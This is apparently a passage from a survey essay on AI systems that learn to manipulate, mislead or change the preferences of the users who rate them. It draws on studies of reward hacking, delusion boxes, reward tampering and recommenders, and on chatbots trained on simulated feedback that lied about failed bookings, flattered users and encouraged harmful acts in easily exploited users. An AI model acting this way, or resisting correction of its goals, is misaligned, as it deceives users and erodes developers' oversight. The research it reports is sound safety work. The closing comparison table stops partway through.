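where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow. If *K* is the smaller quantity, developers are leaving improvements unused. If log *M* is smaller, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose in step with √log *M*, although plain log *M* fitted the smallest proxies about as well. Since √log *M* is only about 40 per cent higher at 300,000 comparisons than at 600, collecting five hundred times as much data brings a fairly modest gain.

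These experiments can't show whether optimisation changes anyone's preferences, because the gold model stays the same. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Human judges also have weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), advises developers to evaluate the final system with fresh human judgements as well as the reward model's score. That should reveal whether the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors, but not whether Nora has come to want the cruise, because her fresh judgement would also be 0.9.

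An agent might also interfere with the reward signal itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before it receives them. One of the paper's idealised agents, a reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited computing power, can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

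Suppose the agent gives probability *P* to the existence of such a box, and expects an average reward of *r̄* if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore try to use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). If *r̄* is 0.7, as when the chatbot finds the cottage, the threshold is about 77 per cent.

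Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations would show itself the observations that count as success. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, since the box can't teach it anything about the world.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour with human drug use, but the delusion box, unlike the pill, falsifies the evidence of success without changing the standard. If the chatbot could edit the company's database of ratings, it could record a 0.9 without Nora noticing. The realistic chess agent that Everitt and colleagues describe could do much the same by altering the program that announces the winner. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes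 defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its inputs, though this requires an accurate model.

### Steering the estimate of what the user wants

Learning a reward function and optimising for it are usually separate stages. A system that does both at once can affect the evidence it learns from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this manipulation.

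A learning process, in their sense, takes a complete history of the system's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the system's actions merely help it to find out those facts. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ), linking each environment μ to reward functions *R*, such that for every complete history *h*

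P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A learning process is *riggable* if the system's choice of policy can change the reward function it should expect to learn, and *unriggable* if it can't. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while succeeding as a doctor is hard and earns 1. How we classify the process depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

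| What the child expects | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

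In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career is right. Asking her is then worth 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1, so asking the father is better by both standards. But the child will ask the mother, because the child is then scored by the banker's standard and gets 9, whereas asking the father would mean being scored by the doctor's and getting 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward in this way.

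Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of a reward for a white win is 50 per cent either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

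A system may also score higher by not asking at all. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a small grid containing both parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, the learning process gave banker and doctor a probability of one half each. The agent learned to go straight to the money. This scored 4.9, which is half of the banker's reward of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Under the doctor's reward, the agent earned −0.1 and could have earned 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

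Nora's chatbot rigs the estimate by asking her husband instead of her. She already has a view about holidays, so we can say the estimate is wrong. The child's case is less clear. If only a parent's answer makes one career the right one, choosing who to ask means choosing what to want, which is closer to taking a pill.

The same can happen with people who haven't made up their minds. Someone who has no preference between saving the pyramids and saving the giant panda may form one when a questioner presses for an answer. A leading question could then create the preference it was supposed to reveal. So whether a system has steered an estimate or changed a preference depends partly on whether the person already had a preference.

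### Changing what the user wants

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender that developers assess by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. For example, it might drive away unpredictable users or strengthen the interests of those who stay.

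Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such changes. The model includes a person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can affect which state comes next. A click expresses the user's reaction at that moment, so a recommender trained to maximise clicks over time is in effect maximising

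the sum over steps *t* of R_θₜ(what happens at step *t*),

where θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step *t*. This is the standard preference theory applied one step at a time, since it judges each moment by the preferences the person has then.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. But its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up genuinely content to eat badly and approves of how the assistant influenced her, though she may be mistaken about her health.

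The number of interactions matters because persuasion may lower the chatbot's score at first and raise it later. Suppose persuading Nora takes a whole session, which she finds tiresome and rates 0.4. Afterwards she gives 0.9 each time the company sells her something like the cruise. Without the persuasion, she would have given 0.7 each time the chatbot found what she originally wanted.

| Number of sessions | Total rating from helping | Total rating from persuading | Worth of persuading by her original preferences |
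|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 3.1 |

Helping scores higher if the objective counts only the present session, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. Persuasion scores higher if the objective adds up three or more sessions, because persuading Nora lowers her rating only once and raises it by 0.2 in every later session. A larger initial drop would only delay the point at which persuasion has the higher total. Even if she rated the first session 0, persuasion would be ahead from the fifth session onwards.

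Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a simple model where a system can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety. In the original example, Nora gives her only rating after the chatbot has changed her mind, so even a single-step objective ranks 0.9 above 0.7. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models may work similarly, since people judge a response after it has affected them. Another of their examples is clickbait, which attracts clicks today but leaves users disillusioned with the site. A single-step objective favours clickbait, while a longer-horizon one includes the later losses.

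A system can also come to pursue later rewards by accident. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" from a learner that behaves as though it weren't there, and say that a change to the training method may "reveal" it. They tested this with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now but gains a whole point at the next step. Their basic learner received credit only for the present step and, as intended, almost never learned to cooperate. They then ran many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Cooperation often spread, because learners that had been cooperating were gaining points from their earlier steps and so tended to be among those copied.

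In a simulated news recommender, the same method changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations could change users' interests, so the result does not show how strongly real recommenders affect people. But it suggests that a company that trains each version of its chatbot on single responses may still select for long-term persuasion if it keeps whichever version has the best ratings over a month.

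This doesn't show that the change is bad for the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems objectionable in one story and welcome in another. Suppose a smoker asks an assistant to find cheap cigarettes and would rate the result 0.7. If the assistant instead persuades him to want to quit and then helps him, he may rate that 0.9, although it was worth only 0.3 by his original preferences. These numbers are the same as Nora's, but most people would be glad for him.

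### Where the analogy with the pill fails

The imaginary adviser raises Ines's score by comparing the available outcomes and choosing the one with the highest number, but a trained policy can raise its score without making that comparison. Suppose Nora's chatbot persuades people in a fraction *q* of conversations and helps in the rest, with each rating given at the end. The average rating is 0.7 + 0.2*q*, and the average worth by the users' original preferences is 0.7 − 0.4*q*. If the chatbot at first persuades one user in a hundred, those conversations score 0.2 higher on average, so training makes persuasion more likely. As *q* approaches 1, the average rating approaches 0.9 and the average worth approaches 0.3.

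This can happen even if the chatbot has no idea what a rating is, as long as it produces some persuasive responses by chance. If it never produces any, training can't reinforce them, however highly they would have scored. So even if persuasion would maximise the rating, a trained system won't necessarily persuade anyone.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that developers should not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that value reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the agent pursues. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the narrower claim that a policy trained by current methods will not *necessarily* act to maximise its reward function. A discussion titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* quotes Turner's later caveat that his argument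 concerned "model-free" policy methods, which train a policy without a model of the environment to plan with. Seth Herd, a participant in the discussion, expects highly capable systems to aim for maximum reward unless their developers take great care to prevent it.

Some evidence suggests that training can make a system more inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, and others on documents describing a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost. They then gave the copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. A version from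 late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the task-completion documents, and 9 per cent after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The description of the grader therefore had a much larger effect on the later version's behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward, and they treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the situation. Whether a model seeks reward matters for predicting how it will behave in new situations. A chatbot that has picked up a habit of praising cruises may do nothing worse than praise them to other customers. If its behaviour instead depends on its representation of what earns high ratings, it might try to change customers' preferences in ways that never came up in training.

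## What studies of recommenders and chatbots have found

Nora might have rated the trip highly because the travel chatbot misled her or because it made her want a cruise. She could find out which by rating the trip again once she knew the facts. If she still wanted a cruise, a researcher would have to ask again a few months later to check whether the change was only temporary. If she still wanted one then, the chatbot had caused a lasting change in what she wants, as the pill does.

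Real people are hard to question this often, and nobody can observe their preferences directly. Some researchers have therefore used simulated users, whose preferences they can look up at any moment. The researchers also have to write the rules for how those preferences change, so a simulation can show what a recommender learns to do if users change in a certain way, but not whether people do change that way.

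### Simulated users of recommenders

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated the incentive that Carroll later described in a general model. They represented each user's preferences and each item as an angle on a circle. The closer an item's angle was to a user's, the more it engaged her. All users began near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender offered a selection of items, the user chose one, and her preferences could then shift.

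The rule for how they moved came from a theory of chosen preferences by the economist Douglas Bernheim and others. A user shifts towards preferences she expects the recommender to satisfy better, but she also gives weight to her current ones. Each step is like taking a small dose of the pill. The researchers also made users choose more consistently at certain angles, so that a recommender could get more engagement from users who had moved there.

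They compared a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise long-term engagement. The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs and scored in three ways.

| Preferences used for scoring | Present-step recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
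| Those users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender scored 31 per cent higher when judged by users' current preferences, which is the only score a platform could record. What it showed them scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. Ines's scores have the same pattern, with a gain by the new preferences and a loss by the original ones.

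The bottom row addresses the objection that people's tastes would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender, and the long-term system did worse by that standard too. The present-step recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which may not be true of real platforms.

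In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simpler simulation about politics. Their system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. They trained it on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, her probability of clicking on articles from her own side rises, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but they say the rule greatly simplifies the real process.

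With left-wing users, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not learn to polarise the centrist, because its recommendations had no noticeable effect on that user's preferences.

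A rough calculation shows why this can increase clicks. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose the system instead shows her seven left-wing articles and then eight right-wing ones, and that these eight raise her chance of clicking left-wing articles to the maximum of 75 per cent. If the last 15 articles are all left-wing, the expected total is 2.8 + 0.8 + 11.25, or about 15 clicks.

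Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a precise test for what they call exploiting user tampering. A system meets it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations never affected preferences. A system that changes users' preferences therefore doesn't meet the test if it would have learned the same recommendations without that effect.

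However, the tampering added little reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record got similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly converged on tampering when a less manipulative policy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could avoid this kind of tampering without losing many clicks.

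### Chatbots trained on simulated feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable experiment with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, they collected new conversations between the latest version of the chatbot and other language models playing users, then trained the chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings those models gave. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

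| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| A booking fails, and only the chatbot can see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | Mostly a misled rating |
| A political question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Approval of an existing view |
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs | Encourage it | Approval of an existing desire |
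| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | A push towards one option |

Only the last situation comes close to giving a user a new preference. But the researchers wrote that simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. They also call the set-up unrealistic.

The experiment's most important result is that the chatbot singled out users who were easy to exploit. In the situation where users want encouragement for something harmful, the researchers divided them into "gameable" users, who reward encouragement, and others, who reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions of gameable users did not call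 them gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose good advice earns a rating of 0.7 from everybody, while harmful encouragement earns 0.9 from gameable users and 0.2 from the rest. Encouraging everyone would average about 0.21, so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the gameable 2 per cent and giving everyone else good advice would average 0.704, which a developer watching the average could hardly tell from the 0.7 for always giving good advice. But in conversations with gameable users, encouragement scores 0.2 higher than good advice, so training reinforces it there.

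Ordinary safety tests might not reveal the problem either. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some situations. In the booking example, however, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the failed booking, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

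These results came from conversations of one or two turns. The researchers also tried optimising over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that developers can't rule out manipulation just by limiting a system to short-term rewards, but not the claim that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

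Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people give such feedback. A small minority plausibly does reward reassurance, but it is less clear that a model could identify those people from real conversations as reliably as it did from the written backgrounds in the simulation.

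### Ratings and clicks from real people

Williams and colleagues draw some support from a 2024 study of human evaluators by Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can lead a language model to mislead the people judging its answers to factual and coding questions. Such ratings are misled in the strict sense, because the evaluators would have judged differently had they known the answers were wrong.

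A platform's records can also differ from what people say they want without anyone being deceived. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

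Overall, participants valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the answers). But they valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. If the company took this time as evidence of satisfaction, it would overestimate how well the algorithm served its users, at least on politics.

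Someone who trusts behaviour more than surveys could reply that people like angry political tweets more than they admit. The study can't settle this, but it shows that following stated preferences also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences, the resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

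The best-known chatbot case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model noticeably more "sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter users or agree with them. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

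In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. We would expect this failure if a flattering reply pleases people now but serves them badly later. But this is a company's explanation of one release, not a controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much of the flattery came from the feedback. Three days is also far too short to learn whether the flattery changed what anyone wanted.

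Controlled experiments show that people rate flattering chatbots more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is among 11 language models. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases on average.

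Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the human verdict against that person. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

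Training on these ratings would therefore reward flattery. But not every participant was necessarily misled. Some people in the second experiment may have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that supported them gave good advice. To show that the higher ratings were mistaken, the researchers would have needed to tell participants what the chatbot had left out and ask them to rate it again.

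### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in real use. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

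About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. Chatbots most often distorted a user's beliefs by endorsing what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing false information. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them.

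The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which a user had acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values received a much lower share.

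The contrast suggests that ratings reflect harm mainly when the user has noticed it. Some users sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, while most of those who adopted a false belief kept believing it. But the low ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers often identified those actions by the user's expressions of regret.

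The users' ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier adds uncertainty too. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreeing. The comparison of thumbs up depends on the line between those two levels.

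A company can avoid passing its users' approval of such replies on to its chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out the three problems. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were troubling. The reward model therefore did not strongly encourage these replies, although users' thumbs-up ratings might have suggested that it would, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

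### Shifts in attitude

Cheng and colleagues also measured how flattery affected people's attitudes. In the first experiment, participants who read the flattering reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read the critical one. In the second, where participants discussed their own conflicts, the difference was about 1 point. The flattered participants were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two kinds of AI in the first experiment, so its result is good evidence that the replies caused the difference.

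But both groups received a reply from an AI, so the results do not show how much flattery changed people's initial attitudes. The other chatbot may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. It may have made people less willing to apologise partly by keeping their attention on their own side of the story.

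A lower willingness to apologise could reflect a change of belief rather than a change of preference. Someone who wants to treat her friend fairly may see no need to apologise once a chatbot convinces her that she was right, even though she still wants to be fair. If she later learned how her friend saw the quarrel, she might want to apologise after all. Cheng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the conversation, so they could not test whether learning the friend's view would have this effect, or how long the lower willingness lasted.

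Milli and colleagues found a smaller shift of a similar kind. Participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side after reading political tweets chosen by the algorithm than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. They felt slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 standard deviations. Participants reported these reactions to individual tweets immediately after reading them.

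Chatbots can also change people's minds when persuasion is the task. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. A study would have to compare the same chatbot before and after training on ratings to show that such training leads it to use this ability on its users. Williams and colleagues made that comparison, but with simulated users.

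### Whether the changes last

Longer-term evidence gives some reason to doubt that these shifts persist. Milli and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Guess and others on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram during an election campaign. Between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other.

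That null result is stronger evidence about lasting attitudes than answers to a question asked straight after a tweet, but it covers only affective polarisation. Someone's taste in videos or news could change while their polarisation stayed the same. An experiment on individual users also misses effects that reach all users. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will then see more anger too.

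The same problem affects Milli and colleagues' comparison. Over the years, an algorithm can influence which accounts people follow, and posts from those accounts then fill their chronological feeds. Both feeds may therefore reflect some of the algorithm's past influence, which would make the measured difference too small.

Observing what people watch can lead to the opposite error of mistaking an existing preference for a new one. Viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to studies that Milli and colleagues recount. Many commentators had suspected that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers there, but those viewers may already have wanted extreme content, in which case the recommender was satisfying a preference it had not created.

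Sharma and colleagues come closest to looking for changed values in real conversations with a chatbot. They count a value judgement as distorted when it is not authentic to the person's own values, much as Noggle distinguishes authentic desires from alien ones. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about 720 (0.048 per cent) and had acted against their values in about 270 (0.018 per cent). They found no case in which a user had actually made a distorted value judgement.

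But their method could hardly have detected a change like the one the pill produces. It relies on users recognising within the same conversation that something has gone wrong, and the researchers point out that people can be distorted without realising it. After taking the pill, Ines would say she loved bus tickets and would have no regrets. If a chatbot changed someone's values as thoroughly, the conversation would likewise show the user endorsing their new values without regret.

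The study also analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. It may reflect a growing influence on users, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

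Researchers may be able to learn more from the records that platforms already keep. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model to infer users' changing preferences from what a recommender had offered them and what they chose. In the simulation, its estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given the true rules of preference change. But this approach assumes that researchers know roughly how preferences lead to choices. Real users also choose out of habit, curiosity or false beliefs, and researchers could not check the estimates against those users' true preferences.

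Of the three effects, ratings given by misled people have the strongest support. Wen and colleagues observed them among human evaluators. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs in real conversations with Claude also gave more thumbs up than average. The preference for flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o also support this effect. Temporary shifts in attitude have good experimental support too, though mostly from questions asked within minutes. The evidence that recommenders or chatbots trained on feedback lastingly change what people want comes from simulations, whose designers assumed that users' preferences would change.

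## Training objectives that try not to reward changing the user

Developers can decide whether training should reward a system for changing what people want even if they don't know how often chatbots do this. An objective that covers a user's future has to score that future by some set of preferences, and the system may be able to influence her preferences by then. The developer could use the preferences she has now, those she will have later, those she would have had without the system, or some other set.

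Ines's pill takes her from +6 to −10 by her original preferences, but gives her +20 by her new ones. An objective that blocks the pill may also block changes that people would welcome. Suppose Maya listens to music every evening and, left to herself, plays folk records. She dislikes jazz, but if a music service played it to her for one evening, she would come to love it and still like folk as much as before. By her present tastes, an evening of folk is worth +1 and one of jazz −1. After the change, jazz would be worth +3. Her scores over ten evenings are as follows.

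| | By her present tastes | By the tastes jazz would give her | By the tastes she has each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk every evening | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Jazz every evening | −10 | +30 | −1 + 27 = +26 |

A service that scores music by her present tastes will never play her jazz. Scoring it by the tastes she has each evening favours jazz, but the same rule also favours Ines's pill.

### Scoring the future by the present standard

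Researchers first studied this problem in agents that might alter their own goals. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a solution that they trace to several earlier writers, including Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. The agent predicts the consequences of each action and scores them with its current reward function, even if the action would change that function.

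Dewey also described an agent that is uncertain which utility function is the right one. According to the online discussion *value learners and wireheading*, this agent assigns each candidate a probability and follows rules for revising those probabilities as it acts and observes. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would have if that future came about. Whether it would give Ines the pill therefore depends on the rules. Life after the pill scores +20 if her latest statements count as the best evidence of what matters, but −10 if anything the pill makes her say is disregarded. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents that learn values have an incentive to influence what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't.

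Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

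They draw a causal influence diagram to find the source of this incentive. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. The agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the grid, one chain runs from the agent's action to the positions of the stones and then to the reward, which is how the designers want the agent to earn it. Another runs from the action to the reward program and then to the reward, which is why the agent has an incentive to use the switches.

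Scoring later events with the present program removes the arrow from the later program to the reward, so flipping a switch no longer directly increases the reward. But the later program still guides the agent's later actions, which move the stones. An agent that takes this into account has the same reason to protect its present goal as Gandhi has to refuse the murder pill. In the grid, it avoids both the switches and the user, and keeps collecting rocks.

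Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive too, by having the agent plan as though all its later actions would serve its present program. It then has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended. But it also has no reason to protect its goal from accidental changes. Which agent is better depends on whether designers are more worried about such changes or about an agent that resists correction.

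### From the system's goal to the user's wants

A developer might try the same approach with a person, by learning what Ines wants now and scoring everything that follows by that standard. But the guarantee for the agent in the grid depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward program is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A person's preferences don't meet this assumption, because they affect the world through what she does. If Nora comes to long for a cruise, she may book one herself, whatever the chatbot does next. Changing her preferences can therefore still raise the score, even if the standard for scoring never changes.

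Carroll and colleagues give an example of this problem. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that scores outcomes by his initial preferences does best by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This outcome scores 0 by his initial preferences, up from −1, but −5 by his new ones.

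In another example, adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Scoring by his initial preferences favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he would rate each step of that life −10. Scoring this way was meant to remove the incentive to change him, but in this case it rewards changing him into someone who regrets the result.

### Eight ways to score the same change

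In Carroll and colleagues' model, each state of mind has its own reward function. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The developer must then choose a rule for scoring the whole sequence of events, because the mathematics alone does not determine what the system should do.

They compare eight such rules. For each rule, the table gives the philosophical view it most resembles and whether the rule favours the pill for Ines and jazz for Maya.

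| Rule | Whose standard it uses | Similar philosophical view | Favours the pill and the jazz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The standard preference theory | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Trusting later gladness | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Counting only present preferences | No |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Dietz's choice-relative rule | No |
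| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with no influence on how she changes | A ban on tampering | No |
| Myopic reward | The person before each step, looking one step ahead | Counting only present preferences | No |
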